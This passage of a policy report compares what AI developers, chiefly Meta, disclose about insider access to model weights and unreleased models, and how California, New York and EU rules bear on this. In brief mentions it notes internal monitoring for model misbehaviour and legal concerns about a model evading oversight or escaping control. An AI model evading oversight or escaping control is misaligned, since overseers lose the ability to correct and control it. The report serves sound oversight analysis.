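# What Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese AI developers disclose about insider access to their models

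## What an insider access disclosure is and how to judge one

An insider access disclosure is a public statement by an AI developer about which people inside its operation can reach its models and how the company limits, logs or checks that access. These disclosures matter most for frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, which only a few companies build. Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the leading Chinese developers are among those companies, and they differ widely in how much they have published. Much of this material appears in frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' policies for handling severe risks from their strongest models, and some of it exists because laws now require it.

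### Weights, release and internal use

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage. The US research organisation RAND (2024) cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). A thief therefore avoids nearly all of the expense, as well as the filters and monitoring that the developer applies to its own service.

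The weights of a closed model stay with the developer and the cloud companies that host it, and customers send requests through a product or a programming interface (an API). Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so guarding particular copies has no value, though insiders can still do other kinds of harm.

Developers also use models themselves, often before the public can and sometimes without ever releasing them. Because of this internal use, a company's most capable model may be available only to its own staff. In February 2026 Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, listed internal-only models that did narrow jobs such as producing training data, none of them more capable than its best public model. By August it had an unreleased model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns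 in latest AI* (2026).

### Who counts as an insider, and what one could do

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) summarises US government definitions of insider risk as having two elements: authorised access, and harm done with that access, whether intended or not. At an AI developer, insiders include employees, contractors, executives who can order exceptions to the rules, and engineers at the cloud company whose machines hold the weights. They can also include a government official who acts through the company by legal order or pressure. RAND warned that companies will find weights much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

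Most obviously, an insider could copy the weights and take them elsewhere, but insiders can also do harm without taking anything. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of Terry Childs, a network engineer with legitimate control of San Francisco's fibre-optic network, who denied the city administrative control over parts of it. Similarly, an insider at an AI developer could secretly change how a model behaves, for instance by training it to favour one person's interests. An insider could also use a powerful unreleased version of the model that lacks the public version's safeguards.

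Secret changes to a model and unsupervised use of it could both help a small group gain power. People who want to seize control of a company or a country have usually needed many others to cooperate, and some of them refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. A capable model without safeguards could do work that the group would otherwise have to recruit specialists to do. A model with a hidden loyalty would act on it in every office that relied on the model, and perhaps pass it on to later models it helped to build. How serious the risk is depends on how capable the models are and how much institutions come to rely on them.

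### The standard controls

Most of the defences are older than AI. Role-based access ties permissions to a job, so someone who changes teams should lose their old permissions. Least privilege limits those permissions to what the job requires. Personnel vetting checks people before they get access and, in stricter settings, continues afterwards.

Other controls apply when someone uses their access. Under a two-person rule, a sensitive action such as opening the weights needs approval from a second authorised person. Hardened workstations run only approved software and require a physical key to log in. Limits on outbound data cap how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and they work because the weights are so large. Two terabytes would take about 23 days to leave at one megabyte a second, but only about half an hour at one gigabyte a second. Logging records who did what,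 but it helps detect misuse only if a person or a program reviews the records.

The *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, gives similar advice on insider threats. It recommends that firms combine least privilege with "quorum-based" controls (another name for the two-person rule), keep accurate records of who holds which permissions, monitor user behaviour for anomalies, label sensitive data and train staff to notice trouble among colleagues. It gives no specific advice on executives or on employees who use unreleased models.

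### RAND's five security levels

Readers cannot tell from a list of controls which attackers those controls would stop. RAND tried to address this with a scale of security levels (SLs), drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level specifies the attacker that a system should be able to withstand and includes a benchmark list of minimum measures.

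| Level | Attacker | Measures that bear on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Least privilege, multifactor authentication, an access log |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive interactions |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Multi-party authorisation, interfaces that make copying harder, an insider threat programme |
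| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on output, occasional integrity tests of employees, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND's scheme first includes insider threats at SL3. RAND left them out of the SL2 threat model, although it called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. It judged SL5 out of reach when it published the scheme in 2024.

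Least privilege, multifactor authentication and an access log are all SL1 measures, so a developer that publishes only those has described protection only against amateurs. SL3 requires the company to cut the number of people with authorised access, but RAND's experts disagreed sharply on how far. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to something like the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

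### Six questions, and Anthropic as a baseline

A disclosure tells an outsider something to the extent that it answers these questions:

1. Who can reach the weights?
2. What stops those people from copying them?
3. Who may use unreleased models, and what logs does that use leave?
4. Which actions need a second person?
5. Do the rules bind executives?
6. Does anyone outside the company check?

Anthropic's disclosures are an example of a fuller set of answers. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new security controls, and the company has updated this information several times since.

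The text describes a specific procedure for access to the weights. Any employee who needs them must authenticate with a physical key, give a reason and get a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic had said as early as July 2023 that it was implementing two-party controls. The text does not give the number of employees with access, so a reader cannot tell where the company falls in the dispute among RAND's experts.

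Anthropic relies partly on limits to outbound data to keep its model weights from being copied. In 2025 it called these limits preliminary and hoped to tighten them until it became very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. Its February 2026 risk report lists ten notable controls for weights. For example, users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and technical blocks keep anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter.

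Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, but not "sophisticated" insiders. It defines the second group broadly, as anyone who has persistent access to such systems or can request temporary access. Before 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's change log records the broader exclusion as a minor revision, made in the same month as the launch, and the 2026 risk report kept it. The two-party rule therefore governs the same people against whom Anthropic does not claim to be secure. RAND's SL3 has no such exemption, so the shared numeral is misleading. Anthropic did say at the launch that it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

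The exclusion also matters outside the company. Anthropic promises protection against corporate espionage teams, and the online critique *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that this promise must cover teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose clouds serve Claude to customers. In the 2025 document, Anthropic addresses this by requiring equivalent controls from its hosting partners, including insider threat protections, audit logs and approval for access.

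The disclosure on internal use is less thorough, though it contains more numbers. According to the February 2026 report, an AI supervisor checked at least a tenth of the code edits and commands that Claude's coding tool made for more than 90% of employees. It flagged about 10,000 items a week. Software filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read the summaries and around 20 full transcripts. This system monitors for misbehaviour by the model, and might not detect an employee misusing a model that follows instructions. Separate security monitoring looks for malicious staff. Filters for misuse such as bioweapons work covered internal traffic "heavily but not universally".

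Anthropic's goals as of October 2026 include having a broader system in place by 1 January 2027. The system would keep central records of all the company's critical AI development and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI.

To guard against tampering with its models, Anthropic requires extra review for some code changes and has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of earlier targets, explains that attackers might modify a trained model to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve their own goals. The check should expose a swapped model, but it would not reveal a hidden loyalty that someone had trained into the approved weights. Anthropic had also been sampling its training data for conflicts with Claude's constitution, its published statement of how the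 model should behave, but stopped doing so routinely because the sampling found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends controls strong enough to keep insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around an internal usage policy. This is one of a set of recommendations for the whole industry that would apply once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to them alone. The 2025 document's two-party rule for "any employee" presumably includes the chief executive, but nothing in the document confirms this.

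Outsiders check some of this. Anthropic holds several security certifications that required audits, and it hires penetration testers. It also reports that third parties reviewed the early design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, but it did not publish those suggestions. The 2026 policy adds a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures, which is a narrower question than whether they work.

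### What a published text can establish

A disclosure is evidence of what a company has promised, but it can't establish whether staff follow the rules. The promise still has some value because employees, journalists and regulators can hold the company to it, and a change log lets anyone see when the company narrows the promise, as happened in May 2025.

A 2026 case shows that insiders can get unsupervised use of a powerful model even when the controls on its weights work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic, following an outside tip in April, found that a handful of contract workers at its data-labeling firms had used a security hole to get an API key and run models outside their assignments. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no classifiers blocking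 dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights.

The public knows about this because Anthropic put it in a risk report. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited the company with revealing a good deal that it did not have to, assuming it was not silently omitting the worst. A reader of any company's account of itself has to assume the same or find an outside source.

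Developers can legitimately withhold some details. RAND accepts that they hold security information they cannot responsibly share, and Anthropic withheld part of its description of two-party control on public safety grounds. An attacker would gain from knowing the exact limit on outbound data, the rules that trigger an alert, or the names of the people who can approve access. It is much harder to see how an attacker would gain from the kind of facts the six questions cover, for example that roughly forty people can reach the weights, that the chief executive needs a second approval like everyone else, or that an auditor tested the system last spring.

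When a company says nothing, though, an outsider cannot tell whether it is keeping a control secret or has no control at all. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem: the company will acknowledge each redaction in a risk report and try to explain it briefly. If the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the redactions are significant, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment publicly, including on whether the redactions were justified.

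## The voluntary commitments and laws that make developers publish

Governments began asking AI developers to publish their safety policies in 2023, and California and the European Union have since turned part of that request into law. Much of what the companies disclose about insiders responds to one of these requests or laws. How precise the disclosures must be depends on the wording of the request or law, and on whether the public or only a regulator can read them.

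### The British request and the Seoul commitments

In September 2023, ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Britain's technology secretary asked leading AI developers to set out their safety policies. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that replied publicly on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. One of the nine areas in the request was security controls, including the protection of model weights. Microsoft's reply addressed each area in turn and is available in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, as *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023). Microsoft relied mainly on OpenAI for frontier models at the time, and said its reply should be read together with OpenAI's.

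The UK government also published its own list of good practices, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which devotes one of its eight security practices to insider risk. It recommends board-level responsibility for protective security, screening of everyone with access to company assets (including temporary and contract workers), and monitoring throughout a person's career. The government called the list a point of reference and did not require anyone to follow it.

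The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The original 16 signatories, listed in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), include Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and one Chinese developer, Zhipu (now also called Z.ai). They affirmed that they would "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to explain how the company would choose and apply protections, such as "robust security controls for unreleased model weights".

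Both phrases are about weights, and neither covers staff who use an unreleased model or secretly change how a model behaves. The phrase about insider threats is in an introductory list of best practices, but the promise of public transparency applies only to the numbered commitments after it. A signatory could therefore keep its word without ever describing its insider threat programme. Even for the numbered commitments, companies may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information. They should then share those details with trusted parties, including the government of the country where they are headquartered, which for Zhipu is China.

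Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025, MLex (2025) reported. By December 2025 there were twenty signatories, and twelve companies, including Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models. About ten months after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed all three Chinese signatories as having agreed to the commitments without publishing anything. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed.

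### California's act

California was the first US state to put such promises into a statute. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. In its analysis, a California State Assembly committee called the act "very light-touch" and much narrower than the frontier AI bill the governor vetoed in 2024.

The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties that bear on insiders apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. Three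 of them concern insiders directly:

- securing unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties";
- reviewing its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally";
- assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

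The Act goes further than the Seoul commitments because it covers tampering as well as theft and treats internal use as a risk in its own right. But a developer only has to describe its approach. It doesn't have to say how many people can reach the weights, whether anyone needs a second approval, or what logs it keeps. The word "unauthorized" also leaves a gap, because a change to a model is authorised if the company's internal rules allow the chief executive to order it.

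The Act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. This definition probably wouldn't cover an insider who trained a model to favour one person's interests or used an unrestricted version to take over a company. The Act also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity.

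#### Reports, redactions and penalties

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they give the office another reasonable schedule in writing. The public cannot obtain these summaries because the Act exempts them from the state's public records law.

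Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft or modification, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an employee copied a frontier model and sold it, the company would not have to report that alone. It also would not have to report a case like the one in 2026, when contract workers used Anthropic's Mythos Preview without its biology filters, because nobody took any weights and no injury followed.

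A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This helps readers tell whether a control is secret or missing, but only if the original document was detailed enough to need redacting.

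The whistleblower provisions may do more to expose misconduct by insiders. A developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act, to the authorities or to a manager with authority over the matter. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the developer need not share it with that person. This exception is the only part of the Act that specifically addresses wrongdoing by executives.

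The Act's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those responsibilities who noticed unusual activity in the access logs would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which the Act leaves in place.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in the large category. A developer can incur a penalty for failing to publish, for a materially false statement about its compliance, or for breaking its own framework. Penalizing broken frameworks makes voluntary promises enforceable, which is probably the Act's most important effect on insider controls. It also gives lawyers a reason to promise less. A single exception would breach "two people must approve every export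 of weights", so it is safer for a company to publish "we use access controls", which is almost impossible to breach.

Outsiders cannot yet judge how the system works in practice. The first official summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due from 1 January 2027, and both will be anonymised and aggregated.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the Code of Practice, which the EU's AI Office published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. A company that refuses to sign must still meet those duties by other means.

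The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to models in this class. Its drafters assumed that it would bind about 5 to 15 providers but warned that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

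Signatories must define a security goal that, like RAND's levels, names the attackers their protections are meant to stop, and insiders have to be among them. The Code then lists particular measures. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that they include:

- background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or the systems that manage them;
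- training in how to recognise and report insider threats;
- sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running software;
- limits on who can enter data centres, with regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, adds encryption of the weights and limits on unmonitored internal access to them. Signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but they must justify the change to the AI Office.

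These security duties last until the developer publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. A model is also exempt if anyone can download a more capable one. This exemption removes the whole security commitment, including the insider measures. That is reasonable for theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than what is already free, but less so for tampering, because a closed model may serve millions of people long after a better open-weight model has appeared, and an insider could still alter it.

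The Code asks for much more detail than California does, but the public sees little of it. The framework need only include a "high-level description" of a company's measures. The company gives the specifics to the AI Office in a Model Report, which must list every security measure, explain how the measures meet the security goal and compare them with standards such as RAND's. EU law protects the confidentiality of these reports, and METR's template provides for publishing summaries only "as necessary". The AI Office should therefore know a good deal about who can access the weights at companies that follow the Code. It may know less about internal use, because the report is due when a company is about to put a model on the market, and a model used only inside the company would not require one.

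Amazon and Microsoft signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, but this committed it to the same insider controls as Amazon and Microsoft. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the AI Act. The European Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included no Chinese developers.

| Developer | Replied to the UK request, 2023 | Seoul commitments | EU Code, 2025 |
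|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | May 2024 | None |
| xAI | No | May 2024 | Safety and Security chapter only |
| Microsoft | Yes | May 2024 | All |
| Amazon | Yes | May 2024 | All |
| Zhipu | No | May 2024 | None |
| MiniMax, 01.AI | No | February 2025 | None |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | No | Not signed | None |

The AI Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission was not due to gain the power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. It would then be able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Any effect on what companies disclose about insider access would therefore be very recent.

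### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's act, it requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, but it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also sets up an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For insider access, it mostly adds a second regulator and a shorter reporting deadline to duties that California already imposes.

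### How the laws changed the companies' documents

The change log in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* attributes the framework's February 2026 revision to the EU Code, the RAISE Act and California's act. Microsoft now assesses any model within the scope of those laws for early signs of dangerous capabilities and gives each model it assesses its baseline security protections, so the laws partly determine which models it protects. The change log lists new risk categories, a new schedule for updates and a scope aligned with the laws, but no changes concerning insiders.

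xAI last updated its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before California's act took effect. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) declares that it complies with the act, and its title echoes the statute's own term, "frontier AI framework". On the catastrophic risks of internal use it has a single sentence, about reviewing risks such as "oversight evasion" before extensive rollout, which closely tracks the statute. Whether that is enough to describe an "approach" is a question for the attorney general or a court, but the text shows how little a company may think it has to write.

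In its April 2026 framework, Meta promises risk reports on internal use, and California's act requires developers to send the state summaries on the same subject. METR's August 2025 template had no section on internal-use reports, but the November 2025 version, the first to draw on California's act, did. So the laws seem to have made internal use a subject that frameworks have to cover. There is less evidence that they have made companies disclose who has access.

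### Whether the laws reach Chinese developers

California's definitions do not limit the act to American companies. The act's wording would cover a Chinese developer that crossed the computing and revenue thresholds, although the attorney general might struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no assets in the state.

The computing threshold is the more immediate obstacle. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the active parameters times the tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's. Newer models may have used far more, but outsiders can't tell unless the developer publishes the figures. California law requires the state's Department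 of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions. One factor the department says it must consider is whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered.

European law applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so it applies more clearly to Chinese companies. But many leading Chinese models are open-weight, and the Code's security duties end when the weights are published. Before then, the duties apply only if no more capable model is already available for download. California's clause on weights also covers only unreleased weights. A Chinese developer that fully accepted both regimes could therefore publish its weights and have no continuing duty to explain who inside the company can access them.

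## Meta's published text, from the open Llama models to the closed Muse models

For several years Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models, so it had little reason to explain which employees could access a finished model. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, a closed model whose weights it kept private. It has since published a revised safety framework and a series of model reports. These cover more subjects than its first framework did, but are vaguer about which staff can access the weights.

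### From Llama to Muse

Muse Spark came from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a research unit that Meta created in 2025 and has spent billions of dollars to staff and equip (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). At first, people could use the model only in Meta's own products. In July, Meta gave outside developers access through an API but did not release the weights.

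Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had already written in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced. When Meta launched Muse Spark, it said it hoped to open future versions. The software engineer Osmani, who regretted the closure, thought that competition, safety and regulation were all pushing Meta towards caution.

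Meta's two frameworks show the same shift. In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta (2025) wrote, "we intend to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". The April 2026 version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, omits that sentence and mentions weights only as one of the things Meta may share if its risk process allows.

Meta's own test results would also have made it hard to justify publishing the weights in April. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concluded that without safeguards the model could help people make chemical or biological weapons, which put it at "high" risk. The safeguards that lowered that risk were mostly refusals and monitoring of users, and someone who has the weights can train the refusals away. For an open release, the framework requires Meta to consider attackers who retrain the model. Meta left such attackers out of the Muse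 Spark assessment because it assumed users would not have the weights.

Meta has since returned partway to open release. In August it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026). Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October, with 816 billion parameters and a licence that limits some commercial use. Meta gave this model extra safety training because its weights would be public, according to the company's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

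Muse Spark Open, released in October, runs on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. An employee who stole a copy of a closed model of similar size could presumably run it at home.

### The access rules in 2025 and 2026

Both frameworks sort models into three risk levels, and both contain a table with a column of security measures for each level. The two columns compare as follows ("exfiltration" means copying data out of the company):

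| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Access "strictly limited to a small number of experts", plus protections against hacking or exfiltration as far as is feasible and "commercially practicable" | Protocols for "heightened access controls to model weights", overseen by the Chief AI Officer, the Director of Alignment and Risk, or both, to prevent tampering or exfiltration as far as is feasible and "commercially practicable" |
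| High | Access "limited to a core research team", plus protections against hacking or exfiltration | Protocols for "heightened access controls to model weights", plus protections against tampering or exfiltration |
| Moderate | Depends on how Meta releases the model | Depends on how Meta deploys the model |

The 2025 wording was imprecise because Meta gave no number for either group, and a "core research team" at a company of its size could be large. But an employee could still have noticed that someone in advertising had access to a high-risk model and known that this broke the rule. "Heightened" controls are harder to check because Meta has not published its normal level of control.

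The exception for what is commercially practicable has also moved. In 2025 it seemed to apply only to the protections against hacking and exfiltration, so the rule limiting access to a small number of experts was unconditional. In 2026 it applies to the access controls themselves. The exception appears only in the critical row, so on paper Meta has more room to relax access controls for its most dangerous models than for those one level below.

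Some of the new wording is better. The 2026 table specifies access to the weights, whereas the 2025 table referred only to "access". It also adds tampering and, for critical models, names the officers in charge. The references to weights and tampering bring Meta's text closer to the wording of California's act, which had taken effect three months earlier.

Meta dated the new framework 7 April 2026 and launched Muse Spark the next day. The framework removed the core-team limit for high-risk models, and Meta rated Muse Spark high-risk before safeguards. Meta redefined the risk levels in the same revision, so Muse Spark might not have counted as high-risk under the old definitions. California's penalties also gave companies an incentive to promise less, which fits the timing. Neither the launch date nor this incentive shows why Meta removed the limit.

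### From "stop development" to "develop with mitigations"

In 2025, a model reached the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning the scenario would not happen without that particular model. Meta now mainly asks whether a model could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, meaning the model would be a material factor. More models will meet this test, so Meta's extra security measures should start earlier.

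Meta also changed what happens at each risk level. The label for critical risk went from "stop development" to "develop with mitigations", and the label for high risk went from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations". The procedures changed less than the labels did. Under the 2025 rules, Meta would pause work on a critical model and investigate whether other barriers to a catastrophe remained. If none did, it would not develop the model further until it had adequate mitigations. The 2026 rules don't require an initial pause, but Meta may continue developing the model only once it has put safeguards in place and validated that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

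The pause mattered for insider access because few people need the weights of a model that nobody is working on. If development continues, researchers and engineers will want to use the model every day, and each may need some form of access.

Meta called its new framework "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). That is fair for model testing, because the framework adds loss of control as a risk area and gives sample pass marks, such as refusing at least 80% of the requests in a test about biological weapons. But the new rules on staff access to weights are less rigorous, because they commit Meta to less than before.

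### Can a company restrict access and keep developing?

A passage in the framework may help explain why the small group of experts disappeared. Meta argues that the security a model at the critical level needs, including "strictly scoping down access to model weights", is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because development "requires broader team interaction with the model".

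Taken literally, this argument means that development has to pause when a model is too dangerous for many people to access, because development needs many people. Meta draws roughly that conclusion when it promises to continue only after safeguards have reduced the risk. But it does not specify what kind of safeguard counts. Muse Spark's rating fell from high to moderate because of protections around the Meta AI product, which do not restrain an employee who has the weights. If Meta rated a critical model the same way, the rating could fall while the danger from insiders stayed the same.

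The argument also conflates access to use a model with access to copy its weights. Most people who develop a model need to run it, read its outputs, test it and submit training jobs, and they can do all of this through internal tools that don't let them copy the weights. RAND recommends such interfaces at SL3. Anthropic has kept developing frontier models under its two-person rule for weights, so at least one large company has combined controlled access with active development.

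Meta has a better case if it means that a very small group cannot do the work. Some engineers have to trace faults across thousands of chips during training, and some researchers need closer access than a chat window gives to study a model's internal computations. Some of RAND's experts doubted that limiting access to the low tens of people could work, but Meta doesn't say how many people its own development needs.

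Even if Meta is right about critical models, its argument does not explain why it changed the rules for high-risk models, one level down. In 2025 Meta was prepared to restrict a high-risk model to a core research team and still keep improving it. It could have enlarged the team, or let more people use the model while limiting who can copy the weights. Meta already publishes one rule that specifies both a group and what that group cannot access. The teams that train a model may not see certain tests that Meta uses to judge the model's risks. Meta's rules on weights no longer include these details.

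### What Meta promises to report

Under its 2026 framework, Meta will publish a preparedness report for each frontier model that it releases, openly or in its products. The report will include an overview of how Meta secures the model's weights against "external or internal threats". Meta may redact trade secrets and will explain why, as far as it safely can. The 2025 framework had no equivalent requirement.

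The framework counts internal deployment as deployment, so its risk levels apply to models that only staff can use. But the public report is due only when Meta releases a model externally, so the public would learn nothing specific about who used an unreleased model. Meta's promise of baseline security "against exfiltration or tampering" by insiders likewise refers to models "we release under this Framework".

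Meta promises a separate report on internal use of its models. It will regularly assess whether such use could cause a catastrophe and give "relevant authorities" a summary "as appropriate". It does not list the public as a recipient. California's act requires such summaries, so Meta has less discretion there than "as appropriate" suggests.

The framework suggests that these internal reports may concentrate on the model's behaviour. Meta expects misuse for cyberattacks or weapons to come mainly from people who use released models, but it thinks loss of control is about as likely in internal use as anywhere else. It recognises that a model could contribute to a chemical or biological attack before release, through internal use or stolen weights. Meta also expects to need systems that analyse how its staff use internal models, but it presents them as part of future work on loss of control and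 does not commit to logging what each employee does.

### What the Muse reports disclose

The Muse Spark report of 28 April 2026 was the first test of the new reporting duty. Its passage on security fills less than a page and lists five "pillars":

- a central inventory of model weights, with a process for finding copies that nobody has registered;
- a sensitivity score for each checkpoint (a saved version of a model), with stricter controls for higher scores;
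- access control;
- a central team that monitors for unauthorised access, tampering or theft and investigates incidents;
- intelligence on likely attackers, which Meta uses to improve its defences.

The inventory and the scores are useful controls against insiders. A company can't control who reads the copies of its model if it doesn't know where they are, and training produces many checkpoints. A forgotten one in an engineer's storage may be nearly as valuable as the finished model.

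Meta writes only one sentence about staff access: "Access to model weights is limited with read/write preventive controls and layered defenses." The systems can therefore block people from reading or changing the weights, but Meta does not say which people or who grants exceptions. The passage never mentions employees or contractors, although Meta had promised in the framework to give an overview covering internal threats. Continuous monitoring implies some kind of log, but Meta does not say what it records, how long it keeps the records or who reviews them. It also does not describe any test of the controls, such as hiring people to try to steal the weights.

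The framework calls for heightened access controls on high-risk models, and Muse Spark was high-risk before Meta applied safeguards. Meta does not confirm in the security passage that it activated those controls. It may do this through the sensitivity scores, which trigger stricter measures, but it does not connect the scores to its risk levels.

The same report says Meta keeps a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark, which has had no alignment training. Testers need a model like this to measure what the ordinary version could do if its refusals failed. The helpful-only version would also rarely refuse an insider who wanted help with a crime. If Meta is considering an open release, its framework also calls for extra training in the dangerous subjects, to find the upper limit of what the model could do. If Meta did this before it published Muse Spark Open, it made a version more dangerous than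 the one anyone can download. Neither the framework nor the security passage says who may use these versions.

Two later reports add nothing on access. Muse Spark Contemplating, which runs several copies of the model together on a hard problem, came out in June. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covers security in two sentences, which refer readers to the five pillars. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published in July, does the same, although Muse Spark 1.1 was a riskier product. Meta offered it to outside developers and could not rule out high risk in cybersecurity as well as in chemistry and biology. Its success rate on one set of hacking challenges rose from 65% to 93%. A model that is better at hacking is more valuable to a thief and might well get a higher sensitivity score under Meta's scheme, but the report mentions no change in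 how Meta protects the weights.

Meta has kept releasing models quickly. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) covered the September version. In October, Meta published a model card for Muse Spark Open and promised a full evaluation report "soon". By then it was calling its policy the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", so the April text may no longer be current.

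### Two officers and a controlling shareholder

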